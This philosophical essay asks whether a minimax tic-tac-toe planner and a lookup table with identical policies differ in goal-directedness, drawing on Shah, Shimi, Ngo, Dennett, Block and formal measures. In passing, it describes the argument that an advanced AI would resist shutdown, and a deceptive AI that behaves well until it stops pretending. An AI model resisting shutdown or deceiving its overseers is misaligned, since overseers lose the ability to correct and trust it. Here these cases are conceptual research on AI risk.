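# Identical behaviour and goal-directedness: can two systems that act alike differ in having goals?

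## Goals, behaviour and the question of what is inside

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal, which people have and falling stones lack. Thermostats, bacteria and chess programs may have it to some degree, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much they have and about what makes a system goal-directed. They disagree partly about whether goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour or of the processing that produces that behaviour.

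Rohin Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), illustrates the difficulty with two tic-tac-toe players. One takes in the board and the rules and finds its move with minimax, an algorithm that runs through every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game. It scores a win for the player as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. It then works backwards from the finished games to score each available move, assuming that the player will always take the highest-scoring option and the opponent the lowest. The player makes the move with the highest score.

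The other player only looks up the current position in a list and makes the move given there. If somebody produced the list by running the minimax player once on every position, the two players will always play identically. The list would not be long, because each of the nine squares is either empty or holds a cross or a nought. That gives at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, most of which never come up in a legal game.

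Shah's intuition was that the planning player is goal-driven and the list-reading player is not, because they respond differently to new situations. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the planner still plays perfectly because it takes the rules as an input. When the list-reading player has two crosses in a row and the third square is free, it still follows the instruction on its list to complete the row, and loses.

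That explanation works because one player responds to a change in the rules and the other does not. But somebody could write a second list for the reversed game and a third for a four-by-four board, and after each addition we would have to find another change to the game that revealed the difference Shah pointed to. The difficult case is when two systems would respond alike to every possible input, including inputs that neither will ever receive, even though one plans its moves and the other reads them from a list.

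### Policies, tables and internal structure

A *policy* is the function from everything a system has observed so far to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. Garcia and adamShimi, in *Goal-Directedness*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, use a simpler form, π: S → A, which maps the current state to an action. That is enough for tic-tac-toe, where the board shows all that matters, but in poker or a conversation the right response depends on what happened earlier, so the input has to be the whole history. In either form, a policy only pairs inputs with outputs. It doesn't specify how a system gets from one to the other, so the planner and the list-reader have the same policy.

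A *lookup table* stores a response for each input history and finds it by matching, without computing it. But something had to compute the entries. A reader of Shah's post therefore suggested that goal-directed behaviour was involved in making the tic-tac-toe table, even if none was involved in using it. Shah agreed that some goal or specification must pick out the wanted behaviour from all the possible behaviours, and added that this goal need not be inside the system.

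*Internal structure* is whatever lies between a system's input and its action. The term is ambiguous because people describe the inside of a system at different levels of detail. One person may mean the source code or the physical state of a brain, while another may mean something more abstract, such as "it searches through possible games". AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, is an example where the level matters. The full program explores many possible continuations before it moves. Its value network, which estimates how promising a position is, can also choose moves without this search and still plays well. The two have a great deal in common at the level of arithmetic on a chip, but they differ at the more abstract level because only the full program searches through many continuations.

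Goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has no generally accepted definition. Garcia and adamShimi describe it as a system's property of aiming at some goal, and note that this needs formalising. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes it only in terms of what a system does: "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely". Garcia and adamShimi recognise two kinds. In one, agents form an internal representation of a desired end state, compare it with their representation of the present, and plan how to get from the present to that end state. In the other, which is implicit, agents represent no goal, but their policies still bring the environment to a certain state.

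On the implicit reading, the list-reading player easily qualifies as goal-directed, since its games reliably end in wins and draws. On the explicit reading, it seems to fail. But a stored list does not by itself disqualify a system. Garcia and adamShimi allow that in a simple world a planning agent might get its *goals* from a preprogrammed lookup table and then plan how to reach them like any other planner.

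### Three ways to predict a machine

Much of the later argument relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's 1971 distinction between three stances a person can take to predict a system. In the *physical stance*, one uses the system's physical state and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, one uses knowledge of how it was built to function. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives the example of a clockwork clock. One could predict that it will show five o'clock in a quarter of an hour by applying physics to the cogs, or simply by knowing that it is a clock. In the *intentional stance*, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett's standard case was a chess-playing computer. Predicting its moves from its physical state would be possible in principle but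 far too difficult in practice, whereas its opponent can predict them fairly well by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board.

On Dennett's account, a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy someone uses to explain and predict it. Anyone facing either of the tic-tac-toe players can assume that it is trying to win, and will rightly expect it to block an open row. This assumption works equally well for both players. Someone who takes the design stance, by contrast, can immediately tell them apart, because only one of them uses a search, while the other uses a list.

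### Why the word needed a definition

Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, came to the subject through a worry about advanced AI. According to what he called the Misspecified Goal argument, very intelligent systems will make long-term plans to achieve their goals, and will end up working against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. Part of the argument is that such a system would resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals while off. The whole argument depends on the system pursuing goals, but Shah found that he could not say exactly which systems do.

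He first considered defining a goal-directed system as one that searches over possible actions and picks the one that scores best by some measure. He thought this was usually right, but neither necessary nor sufficient. A program that picks actions whose names begin with the letter A fits the description but does not seem to be pursuing anything, while many humans pursue goals without having a goal written into their brains. He instead offered a rough characterisation based on behaviour. A system is goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict what the system will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. He thought "human well-being" should count as a goal here and "follow this particular policy" should not, but admitted that he had no theory of where to draw the line.

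He also noticed an ambiguity in his own characterisation. When people say that a system is pursuing a goal, they may mean that goal-based predictions of it are accurate. Or they may be reporting their own ignorance, because they know so little about how it works that "it wants to win" is the best model they have. People once explained rain and wind by the intentions of gods, and stopped when they had a better account. If goal-talk always reports ignorance, then a player would no longer count as having a goal once people learned that it reads its moves from a list, and the planner might no longer count as having one once they learned how minimax works.

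Decision theory seems to offer a firmer account of what it is to have a goal. A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an expected-utility maximiser chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions can be described as maximising some utility function. The theorem does not show that having a goal amounts to fitting this description, though it may seem to.

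In his next post, of 3 December 2018, Shah explained why it cannot be. Take any policy π that picks one action at each point, however pointless its actions. Let *h* be a complete history of observations and actions, and define a utility function over such histories:

*u(h)* = 1 if every action in *h* is the one that π would take at that point, and *u(h)* = 0 otherwise.

Following π earns 1 with certainty. Nothing can earn more than 1. So π maximises *u*, and since π could have been any policy at all, every policy maximises some utility function. (Shah scored each matching action separately. That version needs a proviso where play can end early, because one wrong move might buy several extra turns in which to collect points. Scoring the whole history at once avoids the problem.)

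A robot that only twitches perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The same is true of a tic-tac-toe player that fills the squares from left to right regardless of its opponent, given a function that rewards that pattern. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, sets out the argument that, since any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed, maximising some utility function does not make behaviour goal-directed. It accepts this as technically sound but maintains that Shah missed an important connection between consistent preferences and goals. Grace also disagreed with Shah, arguing that the consistency theorems do point to a pressure towards goal-directedness. Neither response shows that goal-directedness can be defined as maximising some utility function, because that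 definition fits every possible system and so cannot distinguish the goal-directed ones.

Restricting the permitted functions might help. Shah's construction needs a utility function defined over the complete history, including actions. If the function must depend only on the resulting state of the world, or must be simple, it is harder to describe twitching as the pursuit of a goal. Shah himself expected that a system with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down. But whether a function is explicitly represented is a fact about the inside of the system, whereas *u* is derived from the policy alone and so is the same for the planner and the list-reader.

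### The exchange of June 2020

Adam Shimi, another AI safety researcher, took up the problem of definition where Shah had left it. On 8 June 2020 he published a short post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. He defended what may be called the *behavioural account*, the view that a system's complete policy determines how goal-directed it is. On this view, two systems that always behave the same way are equally goal-directed, even if one contains an enormous lookup table and the other a homunculus, a little person at the controls. His reason was that the things people hoped to predict from goal-directedness, such as whether an AI system is safe, are themselves facts about behaviour.

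Shimi left internal structure out of the definition of goal-directedness, but he still expected researchers to examine it in practice. Nobody ever has a system's complete policy, and often only the source code is available, so they would have to use the system's structure to work out how goal-directed it is.

Richard Ngo, also an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments. He thought that goal-directedness, like anger, is most naturally framed in terms of inner states. This is a version of the *structural account*, on which goal-directedness depends at least partly on the processing that produces the behaviour. He was also suspicious of the example, because he did not see how anyone could construct two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically without giving them essentially the same cognition, except by using infinite lookup tables. He held that a situation so far from anything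 people might encounter should not shape everyday concepts.

In the thread, Shimi and Ngo found that they meant different things by "internal structure". Shimi meant source code and physical brain states, while Ngo meant a more abstract description, such as one that separates AlphaGo's search from its value network. By the end, Shimi had given up one of his supporting arguments and said that his case was far less settled than he had assumed, but he still wanted to assign the same goal-directedness to systems with the same behaviour.

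About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi calls his earlier writing on the subject confused and credits Ngo's comments with prompting further thought. He rejects the label of behaviourist, which he takes to mean someone who thinks mental constructs are unnecessary and therefore unreal. The intentional stance, which he favours, freely ascribes beliefs and desires on the basis of behaviour and circumstances. He now makes a more modest claim, that people who talk about goal-directedness care about a range of possible behaviours and would do well to understand that range better. He points out that even a structural definition would have to pick out structures that make a system behave in certain ways. He says the main weakness of his view is that it may be impossible to describe the range precisely enough to formalise it.

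### Three separate questions

Shimi and Ngo were arguing about several questions, and a reader can agree with either of them on one without agreeing on another.

Whether two systems with identical policies but different internals would differ in goal-directedness is a question about what goal-directedness consists in. Someone can answer it while believing that no such pair will ever exist, just as someone can say what a contract would require in circumstances the parties will never meet.

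Whether a system that looks up its responses in a table could behave identically to one that works them out is a question for arithmetic, physics and computer science. This is clearly possible for tic-tac-toe, where the table is small enough to write out by hand. It is much harder for a system that converses, runs errands and copes with surprises, because the number of histories the table must cover multiplies with every further input.

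Whether the pair is possible is a separate question from whether it should influence the concept of goal-directedness. Ngo could concede that a planner and an infinite table would differ in goal-directedness and still refuse to base a definition on them. Someone else could be certain that the table will never exist and still think it the most useful example available, because it holds behaviour fixed while everything else varies.

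## What it means for two systems to behave identically

Two systems have *complete behavioural identity* when they have the same policy. Let H be the set of all possible input histories, and let π_A(*h*) be what system A does after history *h*. Then A and B behave identically if

π_A(*h*) = π_B(*h*) for every *h* in H.

A history that nobody will ever produce counts here as much as one that comes up every day. An *observed match* is much weaker. It means that the two systems have acted alike on the inputs tried so far, but they may act differently on others.

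*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI, calls a policy the *agent function* and distinguishes it from the *agent program*, the implementation running on a machine. In principle, one could write out the policy as a table by trying every sequence of inputs and recording the responses. That table would describe the agent from the outside and might look nothing like the program. A lookup-table player is unusual because its program is a copy of that table.

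### A planner and its table

Shah's two tic-tac-toe players need one adjustment to fit the definition, because only his planner took the rules as an input. In the adjusted version, both players have the ordinary rules built in and receive only the board. (Crosses always start, so the number of marks shows whose turn it is.) The planner uses minimax with the same scores as before. Several moves often tie for the best score, so the planner breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered square, with the squares numbered 1 to 9, row by row from the top left.

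Here is a board with crosses to move and squares 7, 8 and 9 empty:

```
X O X
O O X
– – –
```

The planner works out a score for each empty square:

- A cross on 9 completes the right-hand column and wins, so it scores 1.
- A cross on 7 lets noughts complete the middle column on 8. Noughts could also play 9, which leads to a draw, but minimax assumes the opponent's best reply, so 7 scores −1.
- A cross on 8 blocks the middle column. If noughts reply on 7, crosses win on 9. If noughts reply on 9, the last cross goes on 7 and the game is a draw. Noughts do better with the draw, so 8 scores 0.

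The planner plays 9, having examined ten further boards along the way. Somebody can now run it on every unfinished board and write down only the moves. These are four of the resulting entries, with the planner's scores added for comparison:

| Board, row by row | To move | Stored move | Score from the search (not stored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| – – – / – – – / – – – | crosses | 1 | 0 |
| X – – / – – – / – – – | noughts | 5 | 0 |
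| X O – / – – – / – – – | crosses | 4 | 1 |
| X O X / O O X / – – – | crosses | 9 | 1 |

The program that uses the table can be very short. In his course notes, Pollett (2022) gives a general version that adds the latest observation to the list of everything observed so far, looks up that list in the table and returns the action stored there. The tic-tac-toe table needs only the current board, because neither player's choice of move depends on the order of earlier moves.

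Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, searched every game and found 5,478 different boards. Dubberly Design Office (2019) arrived at the same number by removing the illegal boards from a list of 6,046. The 5,478 boards include the empty board and all finished games, with rotations and reflections counted separately. A table of moves can leave out the 958 finished boards (626 wins for crosses, 316 for noughts and 16 draws), leaving 4,520 entries.

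Treating rotated and reflected boards as the same would cut the 5,478 boards to 765, but the shorter table might no longer match this planner. With a cross on 1 and a nought on 5, the planner plays 2. After a quarter-turn clockwise, the cross is on 3 and the planner plays 1, but turning the stored move along with the board would give 6. Both moves are good enough for a draw.

Both players would fit easily on any computer, so at this scale the pair needs no infinite memory or other idealisation.

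### Boards that never come up

The board in the worked example never arises when the planner plays crosses from the start. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with best play, so the tie-break puts its first cross on 1. The example has crosses on 1, 3 and 6 and noughts on 2, 4 and 5, so the opponent's first reply must have been on 2, 4 or 5. The planner answers a reply on 2 by playing 4, and a reply on 4 or 5 by playing 2. In each case it puts a cross on a square where the example has a nought.

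Now suppose someone changes the table's entry for this board from 9 to 7. The altered table will still play every game from the empty board exactly as the planner does, but it has a different policy, and anyone who set up that board by hand could see the difference. To show that a table matches the planner completely, one has to check all 4,520 entries or know that whoever made the table copied them correctly.

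Two systems can also be equally skilled without behaving identically. Lomont found that a table of 22 entries can play perfectly when it moves first, if it opens in the centre and treats rotated boards as the same. A table of 96 entries covers both sides. He tested this larger table and a full game tree as second player in 100,000 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Neither lost a game, but the table won about 85% and the tree about 78%, so their policies were different.

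Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021) offers two maze-solving programs as an example of different mechanisms with the same behaviour. One has a good set of rules of thumb, while the other uses depth-first search, which follows a path as far as it goes before backing up to try another. Shimi replied that the two would not behave the same in every maze, and might only match on the mazes used to train or test them. He added that if they did match in all situations, the internal differences would be irrelevant. His point about the mazes seems right, but his second claim restates the behavioural account, which someone like Ngo would not accept.

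In another of Xu's examples, the two systems do behave completely identically. A *finite automaton* is a simple machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and finally accepts or rejects the string. In a deterministic automaton, each symbol leads to exactly one next state. A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible next states, and it accepts a string if any possible path ends in acceptance. For every nondeterministic automaton, some deterministic one accepts exactly the same strings, though it may need far more states. For example, to accept only the strings of 0s and 1s whose third symbol from the end is 1, a nondeterministic automaton needs four states and a deterministic one needs eight. Although both automata are finite, they agree on infinitely many strings, and mathematicians can prove this without checking the strings one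 by one.

### Response time, energy and heat

So far only the chosen square has counted as the player's action. Timing their moves would also distinguish the two players. From the empty board, the planner searches all 549,946 nodes of Lomont's game tree, but from the position above it had to search only ten further boards, so it is slow at the start of the game and fast near the end. The table takes roughly the same time for every move.

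McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, discusses the same difficulty for a table that imitates somebody's aunt in a typed conversation. If the judge asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203, the aunt will probably take longer over the division. The judge could therefore distinguish her from a table that replies at a fixed speed or with random pauses. McDermott solves this by storing a time with every character of every reply, so that the program types each one when the aunt would have. The tic-tac-toe table could likewise store a delay with each move. This works as long as looking up a move is faster than searching for it, because a delay can only slow the table down.

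The planner also uses more electricity and gives off more heat during a long search. To match this, one could add a small heater to the table-driven machine and run it on a stored schedule, which is no different in principle from storing the delays.

Whether things like response time and heat should count as behaviour depends on why someone is comparing the systems. If players lose when their clock runs out, the planner can lose because it is slow, and it would be strange to leave time out of its behaviour. Heat rarely matters to an opponent, but it would matter to someone choosing which machine to run on a small battery. The definition of complete identity cannot settle what should count, because it takes the list of possible actions as given.

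### Systems that use chance

Suppose the planner breaks ties at random, so that it opens on each of the nine squares with probability 1/9. A table can have the same policy if it stores these probabilities and samples its move from them. But if the two players each start a game, they will open on different squares eight times out of nine. Systems that use chance can therefore have identical policies and still be observed to act differently.

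Identical behaviour is also harder to discover when agents act partly at random. *Intelligent Agents* points out in a footnote that tabulating such an agent would require trying each input sequence many times to find the probabilities. Any finite number of trials gives only an estimate, so a slightly different policy could always have produced the same record.

The histories also have to be long enough. One player might pick an opening at random when it is switched on and use it in every game, while another picks a new opening at random for each game. In any game considered on its own, both players open in the centre with probability 1/9. But if both open in the centre in their first game, the first player is certain to do so again in the second game, while the other does so with probability 1/9. Someone who compared their policies only within single games would wrongly conclude that they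 were the same.

### Changing the inside

The planner and the table differ sharply in what it takes to reverse their play. To make the planner avoid three in a row, somebody only has to change the sign of its scores, so that completing a row counts as −1 and the opponent completing one counts as 1. Minimax then also models the opponent as avoiding three in a row. On the board from the worked example, 9 now scores −1, and so does 8, because noughts can reply on 7 and force the last cross onto 9. Square 7 scores 0, since noughts will avoid completing their own column on 8 and the game ends in a draw. The planner therefore plays 7 instead of 9.

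In the table, somebody would have to rewrite this entry and every other entry whose answer has changed. The 222 boards with a single empty square can stay as they are, because the player has no choice there. The other 4,298 entries need checking, and the obvious way to do that is to run the reversed planner on each board. Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County list this as a general weakness of table-driven agents, because the whole table needs updating when the environment changes. Xu gives another case where a small internal change has large effects. A near-sighted agent may differ from a far-sighted one only in its *discount parameter*, the number that sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one.

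The planner and the table match on every board, even though they would respond very differently to the same kind of tampering. Someone who changes the sign has made a new system with a new policy, so the change doesn't affect whether the original two behave alike. An objector could say that they never really did, because a system's response to tampering is a counterfactual fact about it, much like its response to a board it will never see. The only difference is that the board is an input and the sign is part of the machine.

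The boundary between a system and its inputs can be moved. Shah's original planner received the choice between the ordinary and the reversed game as part of its input history. When the rules are built in, that choice is an internal setting. The search is almost the same in both versions, but only the version with built-in rules has the same policy as the table. We therefore have to specify what counts as input and what counts as part of the system before asking whether two systems behave identically. The choice of boundary also affects how to interpret proposals such as the one in *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026), which would use interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them. If an intervention changes something inside the system, its results provide evidence that cannot be obtained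 from the policy alone.

### Dispositions and capacities

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), has a distinction that makes this more precise. As a first approximation, he treats a behavioural *disposition* as a set of conditionals that connect inputs to outputs:

if *i*₁ obtains, the system emits *o*₁; if *i*₂ obtains, it emits *o*₂; and so on.

A *capacity* needs conditionals that mention internal states too:

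if *s*ₐ and *i*ₐ obtain, the system emits *o*ₐ; and so on.

Block introduces capacities because a person may be able to hold a conversation without being disposed to, for example if they are paralysed or believe that sensible answers are against their interests. In a machine, the internal condition for exercising this capacity might simply be that its fuses are intact.

A policy is a set of dispositions in this sense, so two systems behave identically in every case exactly when they have the same dispositions. Oddly, this means that a planner with a blown fuse has the same policy as a brick, since neither makes a move on any board. They still differ in capacity, because the planner would play well if its fuse were intact.

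We might therefore also require the same capacities. That rules out the brick, but it does not clearly rule out the table. The planner and the table still match if the only internal condition is an intact fuse, but not if the conditions include the sign of the planner's scores, since the table has no such setting. But somebody could add a complete table for the reversed game and a switch between the two. The combined table would have 9,040 entries and match the planner on both settings.

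To compare capacities, we thus have to list the internal states that count and decide which state of one machine corresponds to which state of the other. Block rejects counting anything that is merely possible. In some possible world a surgeon might have given Jimmy Carter a womb, but this does not give the actual Carter the capacity to bear children. Likewise, the fact that somebody could rewrite the original table does not give it the capacity to play the reversed game. Block also doubts that ascribing a capacity commits people to a huge set of specific conditionals. He thinks they are saying something rather vague about the conditions under which the system would act. This vagueness matters little when we say that someone can play chess, but it makes "the same capacities" hard to use as an exact test of identity.

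Block sets a demanding standard for identical behaviour. On the view he calls psychologism, two systems could have the same dispositions, the same capacities and all the same counterfactual behaviour, yet only one of them be intelligent. His example is a conversational machine that works from a stored list.

### How much can stay hidden

Two systems that match on a detailed description of their outputs, such as each move together with its delay, must also match on any description that leaves some of that detail out, such as the moves alone. The reverse does not hold. The planner and the ordinary table match on moves but not on delays, and Lomont's table and tree both never lose but differ in their moves. Counting more features as behaviour can therefore separate systems that used to match, but it can never make differing systems match.

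At one extreme, an observer might record only whether a player ever loses. Many systems would then count as identical, including some that choose quite different moves. At the other extreme, the observer might record heat, magnetic fields, X-ray results and the response to every possible alteration. A table could hardly match a planner on all of that without becoming a planner itself, so Shimi and Ngo would have no pair of systems to disagree about. If the observer compares only moves, a table and a planner can behave identically while differing in almost everything inside, including whether they contain a score whose sign somebody could reverse.

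## The view that behaviour alone settles goal-directedness

Anyone who calls a planner and its table equally goal-directed needs a reason to ignore the differences inside them. Shimi's reason in 2020 came from what he wanted the concept for:

1. Researchers want to know how goal-directed an AI system is so that they can predict how safe it is and how competitive it is (how well it performs compared with other designs).
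2. A system's safety and competitiveness depend only on its behaviour.
3. So goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour too.

He defended the last step by supposing that it was false. Two systems could then behave identically, and so be equally safe and competitive, but differ in goal-directedness. He thought this would stop people from predicting safety from goal-directedness. He noticed that he was also assuming the prediction is *injective*, meaning that different levels of goal-directedness always go with different levels of safety or competitiveness. He found this plausible because safety and competitiveness seem to vary so much with goal-directedness.

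Let *G* be a system's goal-directedness and *f* the rule that predicts safety and competitiveness from it. If A and B have the same policy, they are equally safe and competitive, so *f*(*G*_A) = *f*(*G*_B). If *f* never gives the same result for two different levels of goal-directedness, then *G*_A = *G*_B.

This argument is valid, but it relies on a strong assumption, because the rule *f* exists only if goal-directedness alone determines a system's safety and competitiveness. The argument also proves more than Shimi wanted. It implies that two systems that behave quite differently but are equally safe and competitive must be equally goal-directed, and it is hard to see why they should be.

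### Anger, wet streets and nuclear weapons

Ngo denied that goal-directedness alone determines whether a system is safe, and compared goal-directedness to anger. We want to know whether people are angry partly because it helps us predict whether they are safe to be around. But two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, because one may be tired and go to sleep instead of starting a fight. Ngo also thought a behavioural definition would miss important parts of anger. For example, angry people often fantasise about punching someone, and people can pretend to be angry.

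Shimi replied that if he only wants to know whether Ngo is angry to predict whether Ngo will throw a punch, he should define anger by behaviour. If Ngo would act exactly the same whether he was furious or pretending, the difference doesn't matter for that prediction. Shimi was assuming complete knowledge of how Ngo would act in every situation. He accepted that people may care about some things that are not entirely about behaviour, such as someone's well-being, but he did not think goal-directedness was one of them.

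His reply is right about punches, but it implies that someone who knew Ngo's complete policy would have no use for the concept of anger, however it was defined, because they could predict any punch from the policy itself. Someone who has only seen Ngo shout once does need the concept, and also benefits from knowing whether he means it, because that affects what he is likely to do next. So the concept of anger is most useful for prediction when the policy is partly unknown, which is also when facts about Ngo's internal state are informative. Shimi could answer that those facts only help people to work out the rest of the behaviour. That is a reasonable view of what the facts are for, but it doesn't show that anger consists in behaviour.

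Another commenter restated Shimi's inference with nonsense words. Suppose we want to predict whether a system is *foo* from whether it is *bar*, and being foo depends only on how big the system is, not on how red it is. By Shimi's reasoning, being bar should also depend only on size. That would follow if size made a system bar, and being bar made it foo. But being bar might instead be one of the things that make a system big. The commenter thought goal-directedness was like this, because goals cause behaviour.

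Although rain is a good predictor of wet streets, two equally wet streets need not have had the same amount of rain, because somebody may have hosed one down. Similarly, two systems might produce the same behaviour from different causes, only one of which is the pursuit of a goal.

The same commenter rejected the assumption that the prediction is injective, arguing that an AI system could be dangerous without having goals. The discussion of *Alignment as Translation*, a post the commenter cited, describes an AI that is dangerous in the way a nuclear weapon is. It might be able to design and print a virus, or set off all the world's nuclear weapons at once, and so make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop. Such a system could be as dangerous as one that deliberately pursues a harmful goal, even though the two differ greatly in goal-directedness.

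The commenter's remaining objection was that researchers want AI to do what humans want, so they need a concept of wanting that applies to humans, and it is much less clear that this concept should be behavioural. Shimi first answered that his questions were about AI systems. When the commenter suggested that Shimi might then need a different word, Shimi agreed that he had replied too quickly and was probably trying to capture the ordinary notion, though he still preferred to begin with systems simpler than humans.

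After rereading Ngo's comment, Shimi agreed that his argument probably failed, and he accepted all of the other commenter's criticisms except the one about people. That commenter was still quite open to a behavioural definition, but did not think Shimi's arguments gave it much support. This seems fair. The behavioural account may be correct, but the usefulness of goal-directedness for predicting safety does not establish it.

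### What Shimi kept

Without the argument from prediction, Shimi's decision to keep treating systems with the same behaviour as equally goal-directed is closer to a proposal about how to use the word than to a conclusion. He hoped at best to split goal-directedness into components, some all-or-nothing and others, such as focus, a matter of degree. He did not expect a single scale, so two systems might differ without either being more goal-directed overall.

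Shimi's 2021 restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, starts from his difficulty in telling whether a given behaviour is the sort of thing a goal-directed system would do. This makes it hard to detect such systems and to understand their risks. A reader pointed out that a goal-directed system might temporarily behave in any way it physically could, for example to deceive people, which seems to leave no characteristic range of behaviour to describe. Shimi answered that the system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it.

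That answer works well for complete policies. A deceptive system and an honest one may behave alike for years, but their policies differ if there is any input history after which the deceptive one would stop pretending, so the behavioural account can treat them differently. The account is less help to someone who has seen only the years of good behaviour, and Shimi was not sure that anyone could yet detect the deception.

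### Dennett's claim that predictability is enough

Shimi did not think his view was original, and said it was much the same as Dennett's intentional stance. In his 1987 book on the subject, Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the stance predicts reliably and extensively really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way.

If Dennett is right, the behavioural account no longer needs premises about safety. How well the intentional stance predicts a system depends on what the system does. It therefore predicts two systems with the same policy equally well in the same circumstances, so on his view they have goals to the same degree.

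The main question is whether being predictable in this way is what having a goal *is*, or only justifies us in ascribing one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes Dennett to be saying that we are justified in ascribing goals when doing so helps to predict behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) studies what it means to treat a system *as if* it were an agent, and leaves open whether true agency requires something more. A supporter of the structural account could accept either position, since we can be justified in ascribing a goal and still be wrong, but would have to reject Dennett's own claim that being predictable in this way is what having a goal is.

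Attributing a goal to something also has to predict its behaviour better than some alternative does. Someone who says that a falling stone wants to reach the ground correctly predicts that it will come down. But Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that a thrown stone follows a parabola, and its supposed desire does not explain why it takes that path. Newton's laws predict the path directly.

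### The probability that something is an agent

Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation. A *device* description gives a system's outputs directly in terms of its inputs. An *agent* description names a utility function and assumes that the system tries to maximise it, with some rate of error. The observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of description and then watches what the system does. Let *M*_g be the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the observed actions, averaged according to how plausible the observer found each one beforehand, and let *M*_d be the same for the device descriptions. Bayes' rule then gives

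P(agent | actions) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the possible goals. A device could respond only to its own last move and to what was directly in front of it. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices (nearly 3 × 10¹⁴).

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, *M*_g was e^−11.31 and *M*_d was e^−18.16, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were overwhelmingly in favour of a device. In another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough. The odds in favour of an agent were still close to 100,000 to 1, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that the extra steps mattered less.

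The experimenter can dictate the triangle's path in this simulator, so the triangle can count as an agent without doing any planning. Orseau and colleagues accept such systems as agents. Their example is AlphaGo's policy network, which suggests moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its behaviour well. They consider a thermostat a borderline case because the mechanical description, "if it is too cold, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the temperature near the setting".

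### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure goal-directedness by asking how well the assumption that a system is optimising a given utility function predicts its actions. To use their measure, one first chooses a utility function *U*. For each average utility the system could achieve, one then finds the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. (*Entropy* measures this randomness.) The resulting family contains optimisers of every level of skill, including terrible ones. The score is how much better the best-fitting member of the family predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess would:

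MEG_*U*(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π\*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here π is the system's policy, π\* ranges over the family, *d* is the action taken, *s* is what the system has observed, and *n* is the number of available actions. The sum runs over all the system's decisions, and E_π is the average over what happens when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural.

Their example is a mouse with a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and then moves once. Getting the cheese has a utility of +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so that its average utility is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The policies in the family go towards the cheese with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β), where β represents the mouse's skill. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives exactly 0.8. The calculation then goes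 as follows:

- The best-fitting policy has an average log probability of 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50.
- A uniform guess has log ½ = −0.69.
- The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

| Probability of going towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese as high a score as one that always gets it. They defend this by saying they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They could have made the avoider's score negative by changing the sign whenever a policy does worse than chance, but left it positive for simplicity.

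Their experiments fit this interpretation. They placed simulated agents in a grid with a cliff along one edge and rewarded them for reaching a goal region. As they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policies scored lower for goal-directedness with respect to the corresponding reward function. Success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation, because many policies would succeed at it.

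### Whether equal policies must get equal scores

Two mice could both always go to the cheese but choose their direction differently. One works out which direction leads to the cheese, while the other follows a two-line table that maps cheese on the left to going left and cheese on the right to going right. Once the environment and *U* are fixed, only π in the formula depends on the mouse. Since the two mice have the same π, both score 0.69. The same is true of any two systems that behave exactly alike in the same environment: their scores will be equal.

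This result follows from the definition, so it can't be evidence for the behavioural account. Someone who thinks processing matters will say the formula measures something other than goal-directedness, or only part of it.

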